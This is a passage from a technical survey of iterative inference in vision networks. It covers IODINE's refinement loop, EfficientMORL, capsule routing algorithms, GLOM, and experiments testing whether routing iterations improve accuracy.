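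IODINE changes N-EM's mixture in one important way. The fixed shares $\pi_k$ become masks $m_{ik}$ that vary from pixel to pixel, so the log-probability of the image is

$$\log p(x \mid z) = \sum_{i} \log \sum_{k} m_{ik} \, p(x_i \mid \mu_{ik}) .$$

Here $\mu_{ik}$ is the colour that slot $k$ predicts at pixel $i$, and $p(x_i \mid \mu_{ik})$ is a Gaussian centred on that colour, with the same noise level everywhere. All slots start with the same learned posterior. A refinement step then goes as follows.

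1. Draw a random description $z_k$ from each slot's current posterior.
2. Decode each description separately into a full-size picture $\mu_k$ and a map of raw mask scores.
3. Apply a softmax over the slots at every pixel, so that the masks add up to one.
4. Compare the resulting mixture with the input image and compute the loss $\mathcal{L}$.
5. Run a backward pass through the decoder to get the gradients of the loss.
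6. Feed the results to the refinement network, which computes a change to each slot's posterior parameters $\lambda_k$, and add that change.

The refinement network receives ten kinds of image-sized input for each slot, which together take up 17 channels.

| Image-sized input | Channels | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 | the original colours |
| Means | 3 | the slot's decoded picture |
| Mask | 1 | the slot's share of each pixel |
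| Mask logits | 1 | the raw mask scores before the softmax |
| Mask posterior | 1 | how well the slot's colours fit each pixel, relative to the other slots |
| Gradient of the means | 3 | how changes to the slot's colours would affect the loss |
| Gradient of the mask | 1 | how changes to its mask would affect the loss |
| Pixelwise likelihood | 1 | how well all slots together explain each pixel |
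| Leave-one-out likelihood | 1 | how well the other slots explain it without this one |
| Coordinates | 2 | horizontal and vertical position |

The mask posterior is the responsibility from N-EM's E-step with equal shares, so IODINE uses the older algorithm's E-step as one of its many inputs. Convolutional layers condense the 17 channels into a single vector. The network then appends two inputs that are not image-sized, the posterior parameters $\lambda_k$ and their gradient $\nabla_{\lambda_k} \mathcal{L}$. On most datasets the combined vector goes through an LSTM, a recurrent unit similar to a GRU, which carries information from one step to the next. The version for Tetris-like blocks does not use an LSTM.

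The network processes each slot separately with the same parameters. Slots influence one another only through the network's inputs, for example when the leave-one-out likelihood shows that another slot already explains a region. In one scene, two slots start on the same large cylinder and settle on different objects a few steps later.

At every step, IODINE feeds the image into the refinement network again, together with new error maps, rather than encoding it into a feature map before the loop. This alone does not settle whether IODINE has feedback to early features. Unlike slot attention, IODINE trains on a weighted sum of the losses from all steps, with more weight on later steps.

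### Scores and ablations

IODINE's foreground ARI was 98.8 on CLEVR6, the same as slot attention's, and 99.2 on Tetrominoes. On Multi-dSprites it was 76.7, compared with 91.3 for slot attention. Greff and colleagues say that IODINE has trouble producing sharp boundaries for these flat shapes and that they don't know why.

They also compared it with MONet, a network that segments one object at a time and never revises earlier ones. MONet scored 96.2 on CLEVR6 and 90.4 on Multi-dSprites. It still loops over objects, but repeatedly revising the same slots doesn't seem necessary for a good score on scenes this simple.

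IODINE failed on more realistic images. On ImageNet photographs it grouped regions mostly by colour, and on textured digits of the kind Tagger had handled it mostly missed the digits. IODINE doesn't need colour to separate objects, since it still did so in greyscale CLEVR scenes.

The researchers removed the refinement network's inputs one at a time. Most removals made no noticeable difference, with two exceptions. Including the gradient of the posterior often improved results and training speed substantially, though it accounts for about 20% of the model's computation. Removing the image made results much worse on the Tetris-like blocks but hardly mattered on CLEVR, presumably because the decoded pictures and the errors together contain much the same information. Because several inputs overlap and the researchers did not remove them in combination, the test provides little evidence about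 which kinds of information the loop needs.

Changing the decoder had a much larger effect. IODINE normally uses the decoder that copies each slot to every position of a grid, as slot attention later did. The researchers kept the same refinement loop but tried a more conventional decoder, which enlarges a small feature grid in stages and does less to favour whole objects. The ARI on CLEVR6 fell from 99 to 67, and single slots often held several objects. The researchers had put little effort into tuning the replacement, so the gap may be exaggerated.

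### More steps, and scenes with several answers

Greff's team trained four versions of IODINE on CLEVR6, with one, two, four and six steps, and then ran each for 15 steps. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five steps, after which neither the grouping nor the reconstruction changed much. Running a model for more steps than in training improved both a little further. But some versions did not reach a lasting fixed point and began to get worse after two to three times as many steps as they had trained with.

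When an image has more than one valid interpretation, repeated runs of the same trained network can give different results. The researchers tested this with Tetris-like blocks that could be divided into pieces in three equally plausible ways. The network divided them differently from run to run, and sometimes invalidly, because each step starts with a random draw. An early draw that slightly favours one division affects the next update, and later steps build on it. The Gaussian posterior can represent only one interpretation at a time, but each run still tends to end with a whole interpretation instead of an average of several.

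Greff and colleagues compare this to how people can switch between two readings of an ambiguous figure. The comparison is loose, because a person switches while still looking at the figure, whereas the network gave different answers in separate runs. They add that the effect would disappear if the network could compute its likelihood exactly, without random samples.

### The price of decoding at every step

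Training IODINE on CLEVR6 takes approximately seven days on eight V100 GPUs. Locatello and colleagues trained slot attention in about 24 hours, also on eight V100 GPUs. Slot attention could process up to 64 images at once on a single GPU, whereas IODINE had processed four.

The difference arises mainly because IODINE, at every step, decodes each slot into a full-size picture, runs a backward pass through the decoder and processes 17 image-sized channels per slot. Training must also store the intermediate results, so memory use grows with the number of slots and the number of steps. Slot attention doesn't decode inside its loop. Since the two networks score the same on CLEVR6, comparing decoded slots with the image at every step isn't necessary for good grouping on that dataset.

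### What remains without the refinement steps

Emami, He and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations*, tried to keep the benefits of IODINE's refinement while doing much less of it. Their network, EfficientMORL, has two stages. The first produces a posterior for every slot using attention with competition, much like slot attention. The second refines the result as IODINE does, but its refinement network receives only the posterior parameters and their gradient, with no image-sized inputs.

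On CLEVR6 and Multi-dSprites, the researchers trained EfficientMORL with three refinement steps, then cut them to one after 100,000 training updates. By then the second and third steps were making only small changes. EfficientMORL scored 96.2 on CLEVR6, 91.2 on Multi-dSprites and 98.2 on Tetrominoes. Training on CLEVR6 took about 17 hours on eight GPUs, with smaller images than the other networks had used. At equal image size, training would take slightly longer than it does for slot attention.

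They then removed the remaining refinement step at test time. On CLEVR6, the network kept 99.1% of the performance it had with that step, on both ARI and reconstruction error, and a forward pass was ten times faster than IODINE's. The KL term of the loss suffered more, so the last step still improved the posteriors, though it had little effect on segmentation. Running six steps instead made the ARI worse. Emami and colleagues attribute this to reducing the number of steps to one during training, after which the refinement network no longer used information from earlier steps. A model that kept three steps throughout training did not have this problem.

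Leaving refinement out of training was far more harmful. Over ten training runs, networks trained without it consistently got stuck early on in poor solutions, such as putting all the foreground objects in one slot. Just one refinement step made this less likely. Here, refinement mainly helped the first stage learn to group objects, and after that it made little difference to the segmentation.

Removing the refinement steps takes away the comparison with the image, but EfficientMORL still groups objects over several steps. Its first stage contains three rounds of attention, each starting from the slots that the previous round produced. When the researchers varied the number of rounds, three gave the best results on CLEVR6.

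## How does routing by agreement work in capsule networks?

The slots in IODINE and slot attention are interchangeable and account for the image region by region. In capsule networks, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and his co-workers developed a few years earlier, the early layers detect parts such as noses and mouths. A loop called routing by agreement then assigns each part to a whole, such as a face. Each type of whole has its own capsule, so the network has a face capsule before it processes any image of a face.

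### What a capsule encodes

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) have each capsule output a vector. The vector's length, which stays below 1, represents the probability that the part or object is present. Its direction encodes properties such as position, size, orientation and texture. To find out which properties a trained network encodes, they changed the 16 numbers in a digit capsule's vector one at a time and decoded each result into an image. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others changed the stroke thickness, or only one part of the digit, such as the loop of a 6.

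One of the two main reasons for building networks around parts and wholes comes from psychology. People seem to parse a scene into a hierarchy, in which a nose belongs to a face and the face to a person, and this hierarchy differs from image to image. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, points out that a computer program can build a new tree in memory for each image, whereas a neural network can't create neurons as it needs them. Capsule networks therefore set aside a group of neurons, called a capsule, in advance for every type of part in every region of the image. For each image, the network activates a few of these capsules and strengthens the right connections between them.

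The other reason is that agreement doesn't depend on viewpoint. If a face turns by 90 degrees, most of the pixels change, but the nose is still in the same place relative to the face. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) represents the pose of each part by a 4 × 4 matrix $M$, as computer graphics does, and stores the relation between part and whole in a learned matrix $W$. The nose then predicts that the pose of the face is $MW$. Moving the camera multiplies every pose by the same matrix $T$, so the prediction becomes $TMW$. The prediction from the mouth changes in the same way, so if the two predictions agreed before, they still agree. If the mouth is above the nose, the predictions disagree from any viewpoint. Agreement is also good evidence that there is a face, because all sixteen entries of two predicted matrices rarely match by chance.

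### Dynamic routing

Sabour and colleagues' network for handwritten digits has 1,152 lower capsules with 8 numbers each, and 10 higher capsules, one per digit, with 16 numbers each. Every pair of a lower capsule $i$ and a higher capsule $j$ has its own learned matrix $W_{ij}$, which turns the lower capsule's output $u_i$ into a prediction for the higher capsule's output:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij} \, u_i .$$

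The network computes these predictions once per image, and the loop then sets how much each one counts. For every pair, the loop keeps a score called the routing logit $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero. One routing iteration goes as follows.

1. A softmax over the higher capsules turns the logits into coupling coefficients:
$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}} .$$
2. Each higher capsule adds up its weighted predictions: $s_j = \sum_i c_{ij} \, \hat{u}_{j|i}$.
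3. A squashing function shortens the sum without changing its direction:
$$v_j = \frac{|s_j|^2}{1 + |s_j|^2} \, \frac{s_j}{|s_j|} .$$
4. The dot product of prediction and output increases or decreases the logit: $b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i} \cdot v_j$.

The softmax makes the higher capsules compete, since each lower capsule divides a total weight of 1 among them. The squashing function keeps lengths below 1 so they can represent probabilities. A sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, one of length 1 becomes 0.5, and one of length 3 becomes 0.9. Sabour and colleagues describe step 4 as providing top-down feedback. This feedback acts only on the couplings, because the lower capsules' outputs and predictions stay fixed throughout the loop.

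### An example with two children

In a small example, two lower capsules, the children, make predictions for two higher capsules, parents A and B. Both children predict (1, 0) for parent A, but for parent B one predicts (1, 0) and the other predicts (−1, 0).

In the first iteration all logits are zero, so each child has a coupling of 0.5 to each parent. The weighted predictions for A add up to (1, 0), which the squashing function shortens to (0.5, 0). The predictions for B cancel, so B's output is zero. The dot product of each child's prediction for A, (1, 0), and A's output, (0.5, 0), is 0.5, so both children's logits for A rise to 0.5, while those for B stay at zero. The next two iterations repeat the calculation with the new logits.

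| Iteration | Logit for A | Coupling to A | Length of A's output | Length of B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.608 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.108 | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0 |

The predictions for B are just as long as those for A. Parent A wins only because its predictions agree.

Nothing in the procedure makes the logits settle. As the coupling to A approaches 1, the length of A's output approaches 0.8, and each further iteration adds almost 0.8 to the logits. The coupling reaches 0.858 in the fourth iteration and is above 0.998 in the tenth. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, show why by rewriting the update without the logits. If $a_{ij}$ is the dot product in step 4, then

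$$c_{ij}^{(t+1)} = \frac{c_{ij}^{(t)} \, e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k c_{ik}^{(t)} \, e^{a_{ik}}} .$$

Each iteration multiplies the old coupling by a factor that is larger for parents with a larger dot product, so a parent's lead keeps growing. The couplings stop changing only if a child has a single parent left, or if all its remaining parents have exactly equal dot products, which is very unlikely. When Paik and colleagues ran trained networks for ten iterations, most couplings fell to about zero and a few rose to about one. They object that this removes uncertainty that the network should keep. For example, an eye that could belong to either of two faces is assigned entirely to one. Slot attention recomputes its scores from scratch at every step, so the shares in the earlier four-region example could level off at 0.979.

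Networks usually stop after about three iterations, before the effect becomes extreme. Sabour and colleagues report that the logits of their trained digit network changed by about 0.00001 on average in the fifth iteration. Such a small change is hard to reconcile with step 4, which keeps adding to a logit as long as the child's prediction agrees with an active parent, unless increases and decreases cancel in the average.

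### EM routing

Hinton and colleagues replaced this procedure in 2018, after finding several faults in it. Representing probability by a vector's length requires the squashing function, which means the loop can't be minimising any sensible objective. The agreement measure barely distinguishes good agreement from very good agreement. The transformation matrices are also large, since mapping one vector of 16 numbers to another takes 256 entries, whereas mapping one 4 × 4 pose matrix to another takes 16.

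Hinton and colleagues' new version uses expectation maximization, the clustering method behind N-EM. It clusters the predictions, which they call votes, where N-EM clustered pixels. A vote $V_{ij}$ is the pose matrix of lower capsule $i$ multiplied by $W_{ij}$ and written as 16 numbers. Each higher capsule is a Gaussian whose mean is its current pose. The assignments $R_{ij}$ of lower to higher capsules start equal.

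The M-step multiplies each $R_{ij}$ by the probability that part $i$ is present, then fits a mean and a variance to the votes in each of the 16 dimensions $h$:

$$\mu_j^h = \frac{\sum_i R_{ij} V_{ij}^h}{\sum_i R_{ij}}, \qquad (\sigma_j^h)^2 = \frac{\sum_i R_{ij} (V_{ij}^h - \mu_j^h)^2}{\sum_i R_{ij}} .$$

It also decides how active the higher capsule should be:

$$a_j = \mathrm{logistic}\Big( \lambda \Big( \beta_a - \sum_h (\beta_u + \log \sigma_j^h) \sum_i R_{ij} \Big) \Big) .$$

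The logistic function turns any number into a probability. A narrow cluster has a small $\sigma$, so $\log \sigma$ is strongly negative and the activation is high, especially if many votes belong to the cluster. The formula is meant to switch a capsule on if the votes can be described more briefly with its Gaussian than without it. Training sets $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$, while $\lambda$ rises on a fixed schedule and makes the decision sharper with each iteration.

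The E-step then reassigns the votes. If $p_j(V_{ij})$ is the density of a vote under the Gaussian of capsule $j$, the new assignment is

$$R_{ij} = \frac{a_j \, p_j(V_{ij})}{\sum_k a_k \, p_k(V_{ik})} .$$

In the two-child example, the votes for parent A coincide, so their variance is zero and the density is infinite. Paik and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.01 to every variance. One round then raises the coupling to A from 0.5 to 0.943, even if both parents are equally active, because A's narrow Gaussian gives its votes a much higher density. Dynamic routing only reached 0.622. The drawback of this speed is that a Gaussian can shrink around even a single vote. Paik and colleagues found that repeated EM routing also left each lower capsule with one parent.

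Unlike ordinary clustering, EM routing fits each Gaussian to different data. Each higher capsule has its own matrices, so the votes from a nose and a mouth may lie close together for the face capsule and far apart for the car capsule. Hinton and colleagues argue that this separates the clusters much better than starting them from different means. Having separate matrices would also allow a trivial solution, in which the matrices shrink every vote to zero and all the votes agree. To prevent this, the loop never changes the matrices, and training adjusts them only to improve classification.

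### Inverted dot-product attention routing

Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*, do without the Gaussians, the squashing function and the activation probabilities. A lower capsule with pose $p_i$ gives the vote $v_{ij} = W_{ij} \, p_i$, and one iteration is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{e^{p_j \cdot v_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{p_k \cdot v_{ik}}}, \qquad p_j \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big( \sum_i r_{ij} \, v_{ij} \Big) .$$

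The higher poses $p_j$ start at zero, so the first iteration weights all higher capsules equally. The routing is called "inverted" because the softmax runs over the higher capsules, which receive information, rather than the lower ones that supply it. Slot attention also applies the softmax over the receivers, and Hinton and colleagues had already described EM routing as attention in the opposite direction.

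This version recomputes the agreement from the parent's latest pose in each iteration, whereas dynamic routing accumulates logits. The two-child example therefore behaves differently. Layer normalisation (without its learned scaling) turns A's first sum, (1, 0), into (1, −1). Its dot product with each vote is then 1, which raises the coupling to A from 0.5 to 0.731. The next sum is longer, but normalisation turns it into (1, −1) again, so the example reaches a fixed point in its second iteration and the coupling stays at 0.731.

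Locatello and colleagues name this method as the capsule method most similar to slot attention. The main difference is that Tsai and colleagues use a separate matrix $W_{ij}$ for each pair of capsules. There are also smaller differences. Tsai and colleagues take a weighted sum where slot attention takes a weighted mean, and they replace the old pose outright instead of passing it through a GRU.

### Updating layers in sequence or together

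A capsule network can have several layers of capsules, for example for edges, noses, faces and people. Dynamic routing and EM routing run all the iterations between the first two layers, fix the result, and then move on to the next pair, so the network can no longer revise the noses when it computes the faces.

Tsai and colleagues update the layers concurrently. After one ordinary pass from bottom to top, all the layers perform each further iteration at the same time, using the values that the layer below had in the previous round. They wanted to make training more stable, because the training signal has to pass through a very long chain of updates when a sequential loop is unrolled. A network with five capsule layers has four sets of connections, so running three iterations for each set in sequence makes a chain of 12 updates. The concurrent version makes a chain of six, with four updates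 in the first pass and two further rounds.

In concurrent routing, the votes can change while the loop runs because the lower poses are also changing. But information still only travels upwards, since each layer's update depends on its own previous state and the layer below, never on the layer above. So clear evidence of a face in one part of a picture can't help the network identify a blurred nose.

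### Capsules and slots

In all three routing methods, the higher units compete with each other, as slots do in slot attention. The methods differ from slot attention in what distinguishes one candidate object from another.

Parent capsules differ from one another because their matrices differ, so capsule routing doesn't need the random starting vectors that slot attention uses. If parents A and B had identical matrices, both would receive the same predictions, and the couplings would stay at 0.5 at every iteration.

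Because the matrices tie each capsule to one type of object, Sabour and colleagues have to assume that each location contains at most one object of any type. They liken this to crowding, people's difficulty in identifying an object when similar ones are nearby. They also excluded pictures with two copies of the same digit.

Hinton now considers fixed types the fundamental weakness of capsules. The designer or the training process has to decide whether a car headlight and an eye are the same kind of part. If one capsule handles both, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if each has its own capsule, the network can't share what they have in common, such as coming in pairs. Slots share a common format and store the object's identity in the vector itself, so similar objects can have similar descriptions. Hinton calls such units universal capsules. A colleague suggested them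 to him in 2019, but the problem of separating identical units put him off, and he writes that he failed to see how important the idea was.

Unlike capsule networks, slot attention has no matrix that relates a part to a whole, such as a nose to a face. It divides an image into objects at a single level and has no built-in way to represent an object's parts or their arrangement.

### GLOM

Hinton's 2021 paper proposes GLOM, a design that keeps the hierarchy but drops both typed capsules and routing. According to its abstract, the paper "does not describe a working system". GLOM has a column of about five vectors at every location in the image. At a location on someone's nostril, the vectors might describe the nostril, the nose, the face, the person and the scene. All locations on the same face should end up with nearly the same face vector. Hinton calls a group of nearly identical vectors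 an island, and the islands at the different levels represent the part-whole tree.

At each step, a vector becomes the weighted average of four things: a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, its own previous value, and an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns. The last of these gives more weight to vectors that are already similar. If $g_i$ is the vector at location $i$, the weight that it gives to location $j$ is

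$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta \, g_i \cdot g_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta \, g_i \cdot g_k)} ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the sharpness. This softmax runs over locations, so candidate objects don't compete through it. GLOM doesn't need that competition, because a location has only one vector per level and can't fully describe two faces at once.

In GLOM, the level above also influences the level below, which none of the routing methods allow. Hinton's example is an eye drawn as a plain circle, which has no orientation and could be a left or a right eye, so it can't give a single correct vote for the pose of the face. EM routing can only change how much the circle's vote counts. In GLOM, the circle's prediction can start vague and become more precise as the network works out the rest of the face.

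Researchers have since built several networks on these ideas. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (Culp, Sabour and Hinton, 2022) uses a simplified version that receives the exact position and shape of each ellipse in a drawing instead of pixels. Five ellipses make up a face or a sheep, and a single ellipse gives little information about which. The network separated two objects even when they overlapped heavily, but failed without the averaging between locations. It needed at least five iterations, and further ones could increase the error. The islands therefore do form, at least when the network is trained with correct answers and given the parts.

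In *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier, Agglomerator, on real images. It combines GLOM's four contributions with learned weights over six steps. It misclassified 11.15% of images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 40.97% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The CIFAR-10 error is close to those of capsule networks, and the CIFAR-100 error is far below the 82% they list for one capsule network. Garau and colleagues show islands that grow from level to level. Yet removing the averaging between columns hardly changed the error in a shorter training run (12.7% without it, 12.8% with it), so the classifier doesn't seem to depend on the mechanism that is supposed to form the islands.

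Other work borrows more loosely from GLOM. *FedPartWhole* (2024) uses GLOM-like columns to help image models cope with unfamiliar visual styles. In *Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training*, Modi and Rawat (2024) built a network that processes image patches in any order and adapts to a single test image. They presented it as the first evidence for one of GLOM's premises, that a single network can compute the description of any location from the image and the location's coordinates. In *Modern GLOM* (October 2026), Modi and Rawat concede that the earlier network relied on a large pretrained encoder, that its representations collapsed when they considered several levels of the hierarchy, and that a full implementation of GLOM is still elusive. Their new version produces a separate whole vector for every part and then clusters these vectors. So far they have shown a five-level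 hierarchy for a face and left the measurements to a later paper.

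## Do capsule routing iterations do useful work?

In dynamic routing, the first iteration does not use agreement, because each higher capsule sums its predictions with equal weights. A network that stops there is an ordinary feedforward network. The loop is useful only if later iterations improve on this equal-weight sum. Researchers have tested this by varying the number of iterations and by removing routing.

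### Early results in favour of iterating

When Sabour and colleagues trained their network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the training loss fell faster and ended lower with three routing iterations than with one. This shows only a better fit to the training images, though, and they add that more iterations tend to make the network overfit. They recommended three iterations partly because the logits of their digit network had almost stopped changing by the fifth. But even in the second iteration, the logits of the trained network changed by only 0.007 on average, which moves a coupling of 0.1 by less than 0.001. Unless increases and decreases cancelled in the average, most couplings can't have moved far from equal.

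Test results are mixed. On single handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the network misclassified 0.34% with one routing iteration and 0.35% with three. Extra iterations helped only when the network was also trained to reconstruct the digit from its capsule, and then the error fell from 0.29% to 0.25%, or four images in 10,000. The gain was much larger on pairs of overlapping digits, where the error fell from 7.5% to 5.2%. This is the best early evidence for routing, and it comes from a task that requires working out which strokes belong to which digit.

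Li, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Network Encapsulation*, varied the number of iterations on CIFAR-10. The error was 14.79% with one iteration, 14.41% with two, 14.28% with three and 14.25% with four. The gain from one iteration to four is 54 of the 10,000 test images, and they don't report how much the error varies between training runs. Their loop also differs from the original. Training failed when they applied the softmax over the higher capsules, so they applied it over the lower ones, which removes the competition between wholes for a part. An ordinary convolutional network of similar size had an error of 12.09%.

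Zhao, Wang and Huang (2020), in *An Efficient Agreement Mechanism in CapsNets By Pairwise Product*, found a larger effect on smallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys taken from many angles. With dynamic routing, accuracy rose from 91.74% with one iteration to 92.73% with two and 93.36% with three. With EM routing, it peaked at 93.55% with two iterations and fell to 92.33% with three. These are averages of three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points, so the rise under dynamic routing is probably real but its size is uncertain.

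They also tested a rule that measures agreement without a loop. For each higher capsule, it multiplies every pair of predictions entry by entry and adds up the products. In the earlier example with two children, both predictions for parent A were (1, 0), so their product is positive. The predictions for parent B were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their product is negative, and a single pass is enough to distinguish the parents. This rule scored 93.60%, slightly above the best result with routing. If iterating helps here because it rewards agreement, the network can get the same benefit in one pass.

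### Replacing the couplings with equal or random ones

Paik and colleagues compared five routing algorithms with two simple substitutes. One gives all connections equal strength and never updates them. The other draws each strength at random between 0.8 and 1.2 at every iteration, which is a fairly mild disturbance. Every network had a capsule layer on top of ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and only the routing differed. CapsNet uses dynamic routing, EMCaps uses EM routing, and the other three are later variants. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

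| | Equal | Random | 2 iterations | 3 iterations | 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 90.86 | 91.09 | 88.93 | 88.41 | 86.49 |
| EMCaps | 93.03 | 93.17 | 92.76 | 92.56 | 92.35 |
| OptimCaps | 93.39 | 93.31 | 93.13 | 93.16 | 92.32 |
| GroupCaps | 91.36 | 91.27 | 91.19 | 91.51 | 90.29 |
| AttnCaps | 93.20 | 93.08 | 83.16 | 70.27 | 42.57 |

For four of the five algorithms, equal couplings did better than routing with any number of iterations tested. CapsNet lost about two and a half points with three iterations and more than four with ten. AttnCaps, which adds to both its outputs and its logits at every step, collapsed. Only GroupCaps improved, by 0.15 points, which is far less than the standard deviation of about 0.8. GroupCaps is also the only one of the five without competition, because it sets the strength of each connection separately instead of dividing a total among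 the higher capsules.

Capsules are meant to cope with changes of viewpoint, so classifying photographs might be the wrong test. Paik and colleagues therefore trained networks on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180. CapsNet scored 61.68% with equal couplings and 59.07% with three routing iterations. When they trained it on centred digits and tested it on digits in random positions, it scored 99.02% with equal couplings and 96.36% with three iterations. On smallNORB, no routing algorithm clearly beat both substitutes.

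Paik and colleagues also trained networks with routing, then replaced it with equal or random couplings at test time. Across ten such swaps on smallNORB, accuracy rose in seven and never fell by more than about half a point, whereas it should have dropped if the networks relied on routing. They suggest that routing makes the couplings too extreme and that the replacements make them less so.

A further test shows how rarely routing affects the predicted class. It compared two ways of reading out the answer from a CapsNet trained on MNIST. One chose the digit whose capsule had the largest activation before routing, and the other chose the one whose capsule had received the strongest connections after routing. Both were right on 95.75% of images and both were wrong on 2.50%, so only one was right on the remaining 1.75%.

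The two-child example shows why the first sum is so hard to improve on. Parent A was already ahead after one iteration, before any coupling had changed, because the conflicting predictions for parent B cancelled in the sum. Even an equally weighted sum therefore favors parents whose predictions agree, and later iterations only widened A's lead.

Routing may have been at a disadvantage in CapsNet, OptimCaps and AttnCaps because the network averaged the ResNet's features over the whole image before forming capsules. The lower capsules therefore didn't correspond to parts in particular places, which left little for routing to assemble. That could explain why Zhao and colleagues, who used several capsule layers, found a gain on smallNORB while Paik and colleagues found none. But EMCaps kept the spatial layout and still didn't benefit from routing on CIFAR-10. Replacing the ResNet with a two-layer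 feature extractor, or adding up to five capsule layers, didn't improve the results either.

### Training without routing

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, removed routing from the original, much shallower capsule network. They trained it from the start with every coupling fixed at $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of higher capsules. The network without routing did slightly better than the version with routing on all four datasets they tried. On CIFAR-10, it scored 76.28%, compared with 74.64% with routing.

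One of the main results in favour of capsules had been their robustness to affine transformations, such as rotation, stretching and shearing. Sabour and colleagues trained on ordinary digits and tested on AffNIST, a set of digits with small affine transformations. Their capsule network scored 79% and a convolutional network 66%. Gu and Tresp's capsule network without routing scored 81.81%, so the robustness must come from another part of the design. When they also made all lower capsules share the same transformation matrices, accuracy rose to 93.21%.

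They explain the result with a short derivation. The input to a higher capsule is

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij} W_{ij} u_i = \sum_i W'_{ij} u_i , \qquad W'_{ij} = c_{ij} W_{ij} .$$

Training can therefore build the couplings into the matrices and make routing unnecessary, but this is exact only if $c_{ij}$ is the same for every image. Routing is meant to make the couplings differ between images, so that a nose can belong to one face in one picture and to another face in the next. The derivation shows that the constant part of the couplings is redundant, but only the experiments can show whether the variable part matters.

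In Gu and Tresp's test on overlapping digits, the network without routing scored 95.49%, compared with about 95% for the network with routing. This is hard to reconcile with Sabour and colleagues' comparison of one iteration and three. One iteration of dynamic routing also means equal couplings, so the two networks without effective routing should behave almost identically. Yet Sabour and colleagues report an error of 7.5% for theirs, while Gu and Tresp's score corresponds to an error of 4.5%. Differences in training or implementation therefore seem to affect the error as much as routing did in the original comparison.

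### When all the layers iterate together

Tsai and colleagues found the clearest benefit from iterating. With their inverted dot-product routing, accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to rise as they increased the number of iterations from one to five. On the same task, dynamic routing got slightly worse with more iterations, while EM routing did best with two iterations and much worse with other numbers.

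The benefit depended on updating the capsule layers concurrently. When the researchers kept the routing formula but updated the layers in sequence, accuracy no longer rose with the number of iterations. Without layer normalisation, accuracy dropped sharply, and at five iterations the network gave every class the same probability.

It is unclear why updating the layers together makes iterations useful. The higher layers might benefit from revised descriptions of the parts, which sequential routing can't provide. Updating the layers together might also make training more stable, as Tsai and colleagues intended, in which case the iterations might mainly help the network learn good parameters. Switching off the later iterations in a trained network, as Paik and colleagues did for other algorithms, would help distinguish these explanations, but Tsai and colleagues don't report such a test.

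Their best network, which used a ResNet feature extractor, reached 95.14% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.11% with about six times as many parameters. They also tested images containing either one digit or two overlapping digits, where their capsule network scored 85.74% and a convolutional network with average pooling scored 79.81%. When they replaced the pooling with learned connections, which gave both networks about the same number of parameters, the convolutional network scored 84.84%. Most of routing's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing it with pooling.

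### Do parse trees form?

A capsule network should build a part-whole tree, called a parse tree, for each image. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) looked for such trees in 121 versions of the dynamic routing network.

Mitterreiter and colleagues measured how much each lower capsule's couplings vary from image to image and converted the result into the number of higher capsules it effectively chooses between. A capsule that always sends its output to the same higher capsule scores zero, and one that uses all its possible destinations equally often scores their full number. In a network with five capsule layers, trained on AffNIST to 99.2% accuracy, the first set of connections scored 4.50. The two middle sets scored 1.72 and 1.79, and the researchers call this routing "almost static". The connections to the output layer scored 3.78 for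 ten possible classes, which they attribute to the class labels used in training. Routing varied even less on CIFAR-10.

Many capsules also became inactive during training. The third and fourth layers started with 16 each, but on average only 7 and 5.9 remained active. Mitterreiter and colleagues trace this to training signals that become too weak to update some capsules. The capsules that stayed active did not behave like detectors of a particular part, because their activity changed when the image was rotated or stretched, even though the part was still there.

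These measurements fill the gap in Gu and Tresp's derivation. If the couplings hardly differ between images, the matrices can absorb almost all of their effect, so removing the routing should do little harm.

Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, built a synthetic dataset to find where the original capsule network goes wrong. Its images show characters made of lines, and the correct parts of each image are known. When trained on few images, the capsule network was much less accurate than a modern convolutional network. When both networks were given features from a third network that had learned to find the parts, both improved and performed about equally well. The capsule network's main difficulty is therefore finding parts, which its early layers do before routing starts. Even with these features, its routing was no better than ordinary convolution at combining parts into wholes.

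Levi and van der Wilk compared several models on combining parts. A set transformer, which lets every part attend to every other part, had less than a tenth of the error of the others, but only with at least two attention layers. Doubling the width of a one-layer version barely helped. Assembling wholes may therefore take more than one step, although these steps were separate layers with their own parameters, not repetitions of a single layer. The comparison did not include the capsule network.

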